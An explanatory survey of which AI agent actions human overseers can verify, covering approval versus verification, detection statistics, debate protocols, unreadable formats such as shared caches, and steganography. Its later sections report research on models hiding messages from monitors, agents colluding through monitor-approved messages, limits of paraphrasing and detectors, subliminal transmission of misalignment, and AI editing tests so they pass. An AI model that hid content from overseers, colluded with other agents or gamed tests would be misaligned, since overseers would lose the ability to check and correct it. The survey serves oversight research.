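# Which Kinds of AI Actions Human Overseers Can Verify

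## What it means to verify an AI's action

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal, usually over several steps, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. Agents now write and run software, send email, fill in web forms and spend money, and companies and lawmakers commonly propose having a person watch them as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Partly in response to such rules, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, defined human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its risks call for it. Whether those people can tell a good action from a bad one depends a good deal on the form the action takes, because a wrong sentence, a wrong line of code and a wrong payment each need a different kind of check.

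Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls existing definitions nebulous and uses four working criteria to pick the 30 products it describes. The system must work with little human input. It must pursue a goal that it has to break into parts, which in practice means making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must also be able to change things outside the conversation and handle vague instructions across related tasks.

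### One trip through every channel

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book her a three-night trip to a conference in Lisbon for under 900 euros. She is also the overseer, the person who must judge whether what the agent has done or is about to do is acceptable. The agent writes her a comparison of flights. It writes and runs a short script that adds up fares and room rates in two currencies. It sends requests to outside programs to reserve a seat, charge her card and email the hotel. It draws a map showing the hotel and the venue, and phones the front desk in a synthetic voice to arrange a late arrival. It also passes her preferences to a second agent as a list of several thousand numbers that no person can read. The agent's output channels are the forms in which it acts, which here are prose, code, tool calls, images, audio and unreadable data.

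A tool call is a structured request to an outside program. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to such programs, each tool has a name and a schema that lists its inputs, and a call gives the tool's name and values for those inputs. A call to book a hotel might contain only a hotel number, two dates and a guest count. A permission prompt is a message that lets the user allow or refuse one call before it runs.

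The trajectory is the whole sequence of steps, from the overseer's request to the last confirmation. The trace is the record of those steps that the overseer can see, which may be partial or summarized. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, uses both words for the complete record. The guide also distinguishes the record from the outcome. If an agent's last message is "Your flight has been booked", the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

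Verifying an AI's action means reaching a well-founded verdict on whether it is correct, safe and within what the user asked for. An action can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a trip, and it also buys travel insurance from a reputable firm, with the right dates and at the right price. The purchase is correct and safe, but she did not ask for it. The verdict must also be more than a lucky guess, so a traveller who correctly guesses that the booking is fine has not verified it.

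### Approval, detection and monitoring

To approve an action is to let it proceed, whether or not anyone has verified it. A traveller who clicks "allow" while reading something else has approved the payment without verifying it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The 97% approval rate by itself is little evidence that users approve without checking, since most of the prompts probably concern routine commands. A more worrying finding is that paid testers in the company's own experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

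Approval does not always involve a person. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes a feature of the coding product Cursor that can approve pull requests (proposed code changes) below a risk level that the user sets. According to Cursor's documentation, the feature does not replace a full code review. A person can also verify actions without approving them, as an auditor does when checking last month's bookings.

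Rules and standards mostly call for human approval. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call and that applications should present confirmation prompts. An application can follow both recommendations even if its user reads none of the prompts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a concern from Fink's legal analysis that the overseer becomes a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures that no one in that position could realistically have prevented.

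Verifying an AI's action is also different from telling whether an AI made something. The traveller already knows that an agent wrote her itinerary; she needs to know whether the 07:40 train exists. Origin doesn't determine accuracy, since a real photograph can show the wrong hotel and an AI-generated map can be correct. But when a picture is offered as proof of the room's condition, or a caller claims to be the hotel manager, verifying the claim includes checking whether the picture or caller is fake, and people struggle to spot fakes.

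Monitoring by another model is the third thing that people confuse with verification. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. This may well stop more bad actions than the user would, but no person has judged the payment, and the overseer now also has to verify how often the classifier errs. A reviewing model can also work as tooling, which covers any instrument beyond reading, looking and listening, such as tests, proof checkers and detectors. If the model points out that the return flight leaves before the conference ends, the traveller can check the two dates herself, whereas a bare "safe" gives her nothing to check.

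### Five conditions for a well-founded verdict

To verify an AI's action, an overseer has to see it, understand it, and have something to compare it with. She also needs enough time to make the comparison, and she has to reach her judgment before the action's effect becomes irreversible.

Overseers often don't see the exact action they are approving. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in a low-level argument, which is one of the inputs to a tool call. For instance, "Book the hotel for the conference" looks fine on the screen, but the call may swap the day and month and request 3 August instead of 8 March. The Model Context Protocol advises applications to show users the inputs before a call is sent, which would help here if the user looks at them.

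Understanding depends on the person as much as on the display. The traveller can see every line of the currency script and still not know whether it converts the hotel price twice. Gaube and colleagues say the overseer must notice the relevant cue and then interpret it correctly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, allow an overseer to be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk.

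Then she needs a standard to check the result against. Sometimes the request supplies one, as when she asked for three nights, but often it does not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that long text and code frequently have no single correct answer, and the same is true of a request for "a good hotel near the venue". *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found, in three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, that people's criteria for a correct result were subjective and changed.

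Anthropic's guide suggests testing whether a standard exists by checking whether two experts independently reach the same verdict. On some judgments, even people assigned to make them don't agree reliably. The annotators for *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that watch agents for unethical behaviour, rated items from 0 to 5 and reached an average agreement score (alpha) of 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A standard can also exist but be too weak to catch an error. Code that is wrong but passes the tests provided contains a silent defect, an error that produces no visible warning.

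Mitchell and colleagues stress that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, so overseers run short of time. Even with enough time, an overseer has to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job that can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

The last condition is that the check happens in time. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a person in the loop provides no meaningful control if they arrive after the consequential change. An overseer can check a refundable room booking that evening, but needs to check a non-refundable fare before it is bought and an email before it is sent. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* therefore calls for confirmation before the action runs, and for an undo function where technically feasible.

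None of the five gives the overseer any power. Oversight also requires power, so it is broader than verification. Sterz and colleagues require causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions, so someone who can only observe fails their test, as does someone whose stop button is broken. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise lists authority and a means of changing the outcome alongside evidence and time, and describes approval without them as "largely formal". A traveller who knows for certain that a booking is wrong has verified it, even if she has no way to cancel it.

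Each channel puts its weight on a different condition. The table reasons from how the channels work, and experiments may well correct it.

| Channel | Example from the trip | Condition under most strain |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "This is the cheapest flight with one stop" | Comparison: the sentence is easy to read, but judging it takes the other fares |
| Code | The script that adds up prices | Understanding: many travellers cannot read it, and a plausible total hides a mistake |
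| Tool calls | The charge to her card | Irreversibility: the effect can follow within seconds of the click |
| Images | The map of hotel and venue | Comparison: nothing in the picture shows whether the pin is in the right place |
| Audio | The call to the front desk | Time: she cannot skim a live call, and the hotel acts on what it hears |
| Unreadable data | The numbers that go to the second agent | Understanding: she can display them all and learn nothing |

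A long trajectory is harder to verify because the overseer has more steps to check and may not be able to see them all. A single wrong date may be in step 40 of 60, and the trace may omit that step. Designers can also make verification easier by restricting what the agent can output. A checkable channel is an output channel restricted enough that an overseer with stated tools can decide whether each output is acceptable. A booking form with two dates and a price cap is closer to a checkable channel than a free-form email is.

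### Catch rate, false alarm rate and the trouble with accuracy

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's job as signal detection, which means picking out a signal from noise. Two numbers describe how well she does it: the catch rate, which is the share of bad actions she rejects, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of good actions she rejects. Neither is useful alone, because she can catch 100% of bad actions by rejecting everything.

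Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, looks like a fair way to combine the two. It misleads badly when bad actions are rare. Take 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time and catches none of the 10. A second reviewer catches 6 and wrongly rejects 99 of the 990 safe actions. Her catch rate is 60%, her false alarm rate is 10%, and her accuracy is only 89.7%. If *b* is the share of harmful actions, then

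accuracy = *b* × catch rate + (1 − *b*) × (1 − false alarm rate)

which for her comes to 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.897. The catch rate, the thing we most want to know, enters with a weight of one hundredth.

Which reviewer is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. The second prevents 6 harmful actions but makes 99 needless refusals, so she is worth having whenever a harmful action is more than 16.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. A drained bank account is clearly more than 16.5 times as bad as a minute of rereading, but a slightly worse seat on the plane may not be.

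Her rejections are also mostly mistaken. She rejects 105 actions and is right about 6 of them, or 5.7%. *PreAct-Bench* applies the same arithmetic to models that monitor agents:

precision = *b* × catch rate / (*b* × catch rate + (1 − *b*) × false alarm rate)

When harmful actions are rare, a person or a model can be quite good at telling them from safe ones and still raise alarms that are nearly all false. Medical screening has the same problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it.

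People also judge differently when the thing they are looking for is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in each block. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and miss rates fell as cancerous cells became more common. Adding reviewers did not help in the 10% condition. If each person is right about a cancerous cell with probability *p*, and they judge independently, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.

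Identifying blood cells differs from reviewing tool calls, but researchers in radiology and airport baggage screening have also found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the same is probably true of people reviewing AI actions. A catch rate therefore depends on the setting as well as the reviewer. Reviewers will probably catch a larger share of bad actions in an experiment where half the actions are bad than in a workplace where one in a thousand is.

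It helps to have more than one kind of evidence about what overseers can verify, because each kind has limits. Theory can establish what any overseer could or could not check under stated assumptions, but not what a tired overseer does check. Experiments can measure the share of bad actions that overseers catch, because the researchers planted those actions and know how many there were, but the participants usually know they are in a study and have little at stake. Records from systems in use have real stakes and real frequencies, but they seldom show what share of bad actions was caught, because they don't count the ones nobody noticed. Interviews reveal what reviewers look at, what they skip and why, but a reviewer's own account is weak evidence of how often that reviewer is right.

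## Theory: when checking is easier than producing

People who expect human oversight of AI to work often assume that checking an answer takes less effort than producing it. This is plainly true for some problems, such as factoring. The obvious way to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 is to divide it by each prime in turn. The first 23 primes leave a remainder, and the 24th, 89, gives 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. The gap grows quickly as the numbers get larger. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that if someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and shows you only the product, finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

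Computer scientists call the class of problems like this NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For the question "Does 8,633 have a divisor between 2 and 90?", the evidence is 89. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without such evidence. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) therefore goes too far when it calls generation "provably harder" than checking for many problems.

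NP is a poor guide to checking in general, because it contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. It also matters whether the checker is given the evidence or has to find it. Someone told only that a 2000-digit number is the product of two primes can do little to check the claim, but can check it quickly if given the primes. An agent can likewise make its work easier to check by providing the right evidence, such as a link to the fare it found.

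### Where the advantage disappears

You can confirm that there is a flight to Lisbon under 300 euros by finding one, but to confirm that there is no cheaper flight, you have to search every fare. Similarly, one input that crashes a program proves that it has a flaw, but to show by testing that it has none, you would have to try every input. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

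Omissions are similarly hard to detect because the overseer has to know what should have been there. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent doing a social science project. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and report only the most surprising one. With 200 subgroups and the usual 5% threshold, about ten would look significant by chance alone. A reader could confirm that every number in the paper is correct and still reach a false conclusion.

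Sometimes checking an idea is harder than producing it because the evidence doesn't exist yet. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for people would take years.

Checking can also be hard because nobody has fully stated the goal. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), gives the example of buying a fridge. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values, but he can't write those values down, so he couldn't check even a mathematical proof that a particular fridge was best. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) similarly argues that when people work with AI, they would still have to specify what they want even if automatic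 checking were perfect.

The need for expertise also narrows the gap between checking and producing. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, gives the example of deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve correctly models a growth process. Deciding this takes roughly as much competence as building the model, and often more, "because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid".

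Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's real quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. Wei is interested in training, and he predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. A person approving one payment has less need to rank solutions or check thousands of cases at once. She mostly needs a clear standard and a check that reliably shows whether the payment meets it. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, but a layperson can quickly check only some of this, such as whether the photos load, and not whether the site stores passwords safely.

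Preparation can make checking easier. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a maths problem and a broad set of tests for a program. But the preparation has to be sound. Li and colleagues note that when developers set up a training environment slightly wrong, AI systems often find ways to cheat, such as editing the tests so that they always pass.

### Rice's theorem and code review

Automatic checking of code has a hard limit, even though a program has an exact meaning. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, covers any property of what programs do when they run, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. It says that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

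To see why, suppose someone built a perfect detector for programs that email your card number to a stranger. Take any calculation that sends no email, and write a new program that runs the calculation and then emails the number. The new program leaks the number exactly when the calculation finishes, so the detector would reveal whether any such calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every calculation.

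So every automatic reviewer must be wrong about some programs or fail to give a verdict on them. People can still verify particular programs. A programmer can easily prove that a script that adds up ten prices will finish and give the right total, and engineers can use proof checkers to do the same for much larger programs. An overseer can also refuse any code whose safety isn't clear and ask the agent for something simpler. She will reject some good programs, which raises her false alarm rate, but she no longer needs a method that works on every program. The policy depends on her judgment of what is clearly safe, and a clever author might write code that looks clearly safe but isn't.

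A proof also has to address the right claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool runs, and the verdict the tool returns. A validated tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but no tool guarantees that the artefact matches the claim. For example, a proof that the traveller's script adds up every price correctly doesn't show that the total is right if half the prices are in the wrong currency.

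### Is checking generally easier? Christiano against Wentworth

Alignment researchers disagree about how common the hard cases are. This matters because one popular plan is to hand much of alignment research to AI and have people check the results. Paul Christiano is optimistic in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that people couldn't verify such work. In Christiano's experience of research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Asked for examples, he said it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to confirm that a graphics chip works than to build it. He limited his claim about software to cases where the checker can run the program and the author explains it clearly and writes good tests.

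Christiano uses the term "inaccessible information" for facts that people can't check directly and that an AI trained on checkable facts wouldn't learn to report correctly. For example, people can check what someone says but not what that person is thinking, and they can read their bank statement, but it could be false. An AI may well know such facts, since a good model of a person's thoughts helps it predict their words, but it is hard to get the AI to report them. An AI that gives whatever answer its trainers will find most believable can pass every check that an honest AI passes. Christiano compares relying only on checkable measures to running a company entirely by quick experiments on easily measured numbers. The company would let its code decay and use up its customers' goodwill, because its experiments wouldn't measure code quality or goodwill.

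Wentworth thinks hidden faults are normal. He says that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would find faults he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research by AI to have similar faults. If he outsources part of an app and gets back a large chunk of C code, stating exactly what he wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code. And if 100 workers each make one part of a product and it fails, he may be unable to tell even afterwards whether his own part was to blame.

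The household goods are weak evidence. Wentworth offers no survey of them and agrees that a proper test would be costly. Other readers objected that anyone can tell whether a pepper grinder grinds pepper without knowing how to make one. He answers that some properties we care about are not easy to check, such as whether a desk will give us a sore neck after a month. That seems right, but it doesn't show that checking is as hard as producing.

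Christiano and Wentworth are partly answering different questions. Christiano asks whether checking gives a meaningful chance of catching bad work, which he considers enough for delegation, while Wentworth asks whether it catches every fault that matters. Both could be right, in which case whose point matters more depends on how much harm a single missed fault would do. A decent chance of catching errors is enough for a hotel booking, but probably not for software that runs a power grid.

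Deception makes the problem worse, because a dishonest author can put all their effort into hiding one flaw while the reviewer has to search the whole program. Christiano proposes having another AI look for the flaw, so that a person only has to confirm it. He asked for an example of a flaw that is hard to confirm even after it has been pointed out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so the lack of known ones proves little. Christiano answered that people can still look for flaws that take many hours or much expertise to confirm. He had looked at some entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious C code, and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out.

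### How questioning helps a weak judge

Someone who can't judge a whole argument may still be able to judge a small piece of it. In an interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science, a powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks questions that are likely to expose the claim if it is false. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organiser who picks requirements of a schedule at random and checks them against fixed records. Eleven random checks will expose a bad schedule more than 95% of the time if it breaks 25 of 100 requirements, but only about 10% of the time if it breaks one.

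Zhang and colleagues also allow for a verifier who makes mistakes, as people do. Each extra check then adds another chance of rejecting a good schedule. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a faultless schedule may pass all eleven only 57% of the time (0.95¹¹).

Debate uses a second AI to decide where the judge should look. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who picks a winner. One of its examples is counting primes. In a small version, Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many fall in each half of the range, and claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second figure is wrong and picks that half. Alice splits it and claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks the second part again.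 She then claims one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16. Bob picks 15 and 16, so Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up at each split and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. A range up to 2¹⁰⁰, which no computer could go through number by number, would take only 100 splits.

Each round lets the same judge settle harder questions. Let *H* be a quick procedure that the judge can carry out on a question *q*. A judge working alone can settle the problems in P. A judge who checks evidence *x* from one AI can settle those in NP. When an opponent may answer with *y*, the judge can settle questions of the form

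∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

which means "there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H* accepts". The claim that an agent has written a safe program fits this form: Alice offers the program, and Bob loses unless he finds an input that breaks it. Debate can therefore reach the statements about all cases that defeat a lone checker, provided that Bob finds the bad input when there is one.

Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, every problem in PSPACE has a quick judge for whom perfect play in the debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that reading about 20 bits is enough for the judge when the input is a million bits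 long.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, a judge who applies *H* without error, and a question with a definite answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, add that the two AI systems need equal ability and the right incentives, and that one of them must be truthful. Irving and colleagues base the whole approach on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

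The original result could require the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, later designed versions of debate that avoid this for some problems. A dishonest debater with limited computing power can still build a long, complicated argument whose flaw the honest debater can't find or can't explain simply. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

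Li and colleagues address this problem by penalising fragile arguments. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some assumption, when in fact most don't. If she lists 66 papers as support, at least 17 of them don't support it, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one by picking at random. If she lists exactly 50, a single wrong one is enough to overturn her claim, but Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, and she loses. They also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Chen and colleagues do without the second debater by similarly assuming that the final answer would stay the same if a small share of the human judgments were wrong.

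Real judges are much less reliable than *H*. Irving and colleagues worry that people will side with whatever they already believe, and that they might follow any three statements of a 100-statement debate but lose track of the whole. Some arguments depend on concepts that the judge doesn't understand, or on adding up many pieces of weak evidence. The judge also needs some facts that neither debater can fake, since a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge can't see the coin.

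### Predictions for each channel

If this theory describes people as well as algorithms, readers of AI-written text should catch false statements more often when they can look them up than when they have to judge from the text alone. They should catch omissions less often. For example, fewer readers should notice when a hotel summary leaves out the cancellation fee than when it gives the wrong fee.

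Code reviewers will probably confirm a bug that someone points out far more often than they would find it on their own. Tests should help with the cases they cover but do little to reveal silent defects elsewhere. Deliberately hidden flaws should be the hardest to find.

A single tool call should be among the easiest actions to check, as long as the overseer can see its inputs, because she can compare details such as dates and price directly with the request. She should miss more harmful calls when the harm depends on something outside the call, such as the contents of a file it deletes. Long trajectories should be harder to check than single calls, even if every step is equally easy. An overseer who judges each step correctly 99% of the time will get through 60 steps without a mistake only 55% of the time. A plan that fails if any one step is wrong is also fragile in Li and colleagues' sense,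 so spot checks should help little.

People should be good at checking whether a picture matches a description, such as whether a hotel room has a balcony. They should be bad at judging whether the room exists, since the picture alone gives them no independent fact to check it against. Similarly, people listening to a recorded voice should be able to confirm that the caller gave the right arrival time, but have much more trouble telling whether the caller works at the hotel.

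## Theory: outputs whose content no reader can see

Questioning and debate help a judge only if she can read the output. Some outputs are in formats people can't read, such as the weights of an AI model (the numbers it learned in training), and others would take months to read. An overseer also can't rule out a hidden message in an ordinary email, picture or recording just by reading, looking or listening. Tools restore some oversight in all of these cases, but theory shows that certain hidden content can defeat every efficient tool.

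### Formats that people cannot read

When the traveller's agent passes its list of numbers to a second agent, the two are using latent communication, in which AI agents exchange internal data instead of text. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as long lists of numbers, called vectors. Normally the first agent turns its vectors into text and the second computes new ones from it, so whatever the first didn't write down is lost. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), agents instead pass on the vectors from the model's last layer. Other systems pass on the KV cache, a store of vectors from every layer that lets the model look back at earlier tokens. If a model has 36 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, the cache for a 500-token message contains about 37 million numbers.

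Developers have a good reason to let agents share caches, because it often works better than text. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) tested pairs of Qwen3 models in which the receiving agent hadn't seen the context. Sharing caches beat both text and an earlier cache-sharing method in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reduces the data exchanged by sending the cache from only one layer. As the performance gap grows, developers will be more tempted to give up the readable record, which is one argument for forbidding such channels.

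*KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark that reveals whether anyone has altered a cache on its way between agents. The traveller could use it to check that the second agent received exactly what the first one sent, but not whether the cache included her card number. She could ask the first agent for a summary in words, but would have to trust that the summary was complete.

Other unreadable formats have the same problem: the available tools answer some of the overseer's questions and leave others open.

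| Format | Tool that restores some oversight | What the tool leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file | The key | Everything, if the overseer doesn't have the key |
| Compiled program | A disassembler, which recovers the machine instructions, and trial runs in isolation | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tried |
| DNA or protein sequence | Software that compares it with known dangerous sequences | Dangerous sequences unlike any in the database |
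| Vectors passed between agents | A watermark against tampering | What the numbers mean |
| Model weights | Tests of the model's answers and measurements of its internal activity | Behaviour that only rare inputs set off |

### Outputs too large to read

Suppose a travel company has an agent write 50,000 hotel descriptions of 100 words each. Anyone can read one, but at 240 words a minute a person would need about 347 hours to read them all. As with the conference schedule, random checks expose common errors but rarely find an error that occurs only once. An overseer who reads 300 descriptions and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the set contain one, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If only one description were bad, she would have to read 47,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

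A reader can also use a search tool, which covers every description but finds only the phrases she thinks to search for. Or she can have another model summarise the set, though the summary may leave out what matters. A proof checker does better because it can check every line of a proof of any length, but it works only on formally stated claims.

### Hidden messages

Steganography hides a message inside an innocent-looking one to conceal that it exists, whereas encryption conceals only its content. In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons illustrated the problem with two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through a warden, who will put them in solitary confinement if he detects a code.

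Christian Cachin, another cryptographer, later defined security by comparing two probability distributions: *C*, the distribution of innocent messages, and *S*, the distribution of messages with hidden content. The relative entropy between them is

D(*C*‖*S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) log₂ [*C*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)]

where the sum runs over all possible messages *x*. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and the warden then can't do better than guess, even with unlimited computing power. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that under this definition, which treats messages as independent draws from one distribution, the most that Alice can hide per message equals the entropy of the innocent source. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. A form letter that never varies has an entropy of zero, so it can't hide anything.

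In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford proved that, if Alice can draw samples of innocent messages, she can securely hide a secret from a warden with limited computing power if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes seems to be. Most cryptographers believe that they exist, but a proof would also show that P and NP are different. The theorem holds even if the warden knows the hiding method and the distribution of innocent messages and chooses the secret text, as long as he doesn't have the key that Alice and Bob share.

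The theorem also assumes that innocent messages vary enough and that the warden only reads them. A language model easily meets the first condition because it writes by sampling, although a warden who expects human prose might notice that the model's text differs from it. Hopper and colleagues also allow messages made of actions and pauses, so in principle an agent's choice or timing of tool calls could carry a hidden message.

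Some channels have much more room for hidden content than others. If a writer can choose freely between two equally likely synonyms for every word, a 500-word text can hide up to 500 bits, or about 62 characters, enough for a password. A one-megapixel image with one free bit per pixel can hide a million bits, or roughly 20,000 English words. A minute of audio at 44,100 samples a second, with one free bit per sample, can hide about 2.6 million bits.

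These figures are illustrative. If writers choose one of two synonyms 90% of the time, the choice carries only 0.47 bits, and the limit for 500 words falls to about 235 bits. Neighbouring pixels and samples also depend on each other, which reduces the number of free choices. But a word with several natural alternatives can carry more than one bit.

### How much current models can hide

In experiments, models have hidden far less than these limits allow. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* found in preliminary tests that commercial models could hide up to 24 bits when asked to, with up to 65% accuracy. *NEST* tested 34 models and found that the best could reliably hide short sequences of digits, but none could carry out hidden reasoning while writing a plausible answer to an unrelated question. The newest models it names, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer current, so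 its results may understate what today's models can do.

Training also helps with some kinds of hiding more than others. *StegoBench* trained models on 18 known hiding methods and found that they learned well when the method depended on local word choices, but were much less reliable when it required control over a text's structure. Larger models were often no better than smaller ones.

Even a tiny capacity for hidden messages can matter, since one bit is enough to convey "buy" or "sell". *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that after repeated interaction, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents could use messages that a monitoring model had approved to convey which of four confidential findings was true. Their accuracy was 98.8%, against 25% by chance.

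One defence is to rewrite messages before they arrive. Hopper and colleagues point out that a warden who replaces each message with an independent one destroys all hidden content, but also destroys the prisoners' legitimate content. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so it can remove a signal carried by word choice but not one carried by which facts the sender mentions. Some systems paraphrase only the messages that a detector flags, and *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) warns that their protection depends on which hidden messages the detector recognises.

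Detectors have a difficulty of their own. Classical methods compare a message with known innocent ones, but Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, note that nobody has a reliable sample of innocent AI reasoning to compare with. They propose measuring what a message does for its reader. A receiver who may know the code and a trusted model of similar ability, the sentinel, attempt the same task with and without the message. The steganographic gap is

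Δ = (receiver's gain from the message) − (sentinel's gain from the message)

If a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 80% but the sentinel's only from 50% to 55%, the 25-point gap between their gains suggests that the receiver is getting something from the text that the sentinel can't. Such a gap can reveal even a message that is perfectly hidden in Cachin's sense. But the auditor has to pick a task for which the hidden content is useful. A test on booking flights would probably miss a hidden message about share prices.

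Overseers with access to the model can measure its internal activity. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) used such measurements to distinguish unmodified models from versions trained to hide 32-bit secrets, across five base models. The method needs an unmodified version for comparison, which an outside customer may not have.

### Traits that pass through training data

Data can also carry information that nobody meant to hide. Cloud, Le and colleagues described how one model can pick up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and more fully in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and trained a "student" copy of the same model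 on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. After training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect.

The same thing happened with misalignment, a more worrying trait. The researchers used as the teacher a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly in general. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Almost 10% of the student's answers were still misaligned, and some called for crime or violence. For students of well-behaved teachers, the rate was less than 1%. Neither people inspecting the most common number sequences nor a model asked to look for references to the trait reliably found any.

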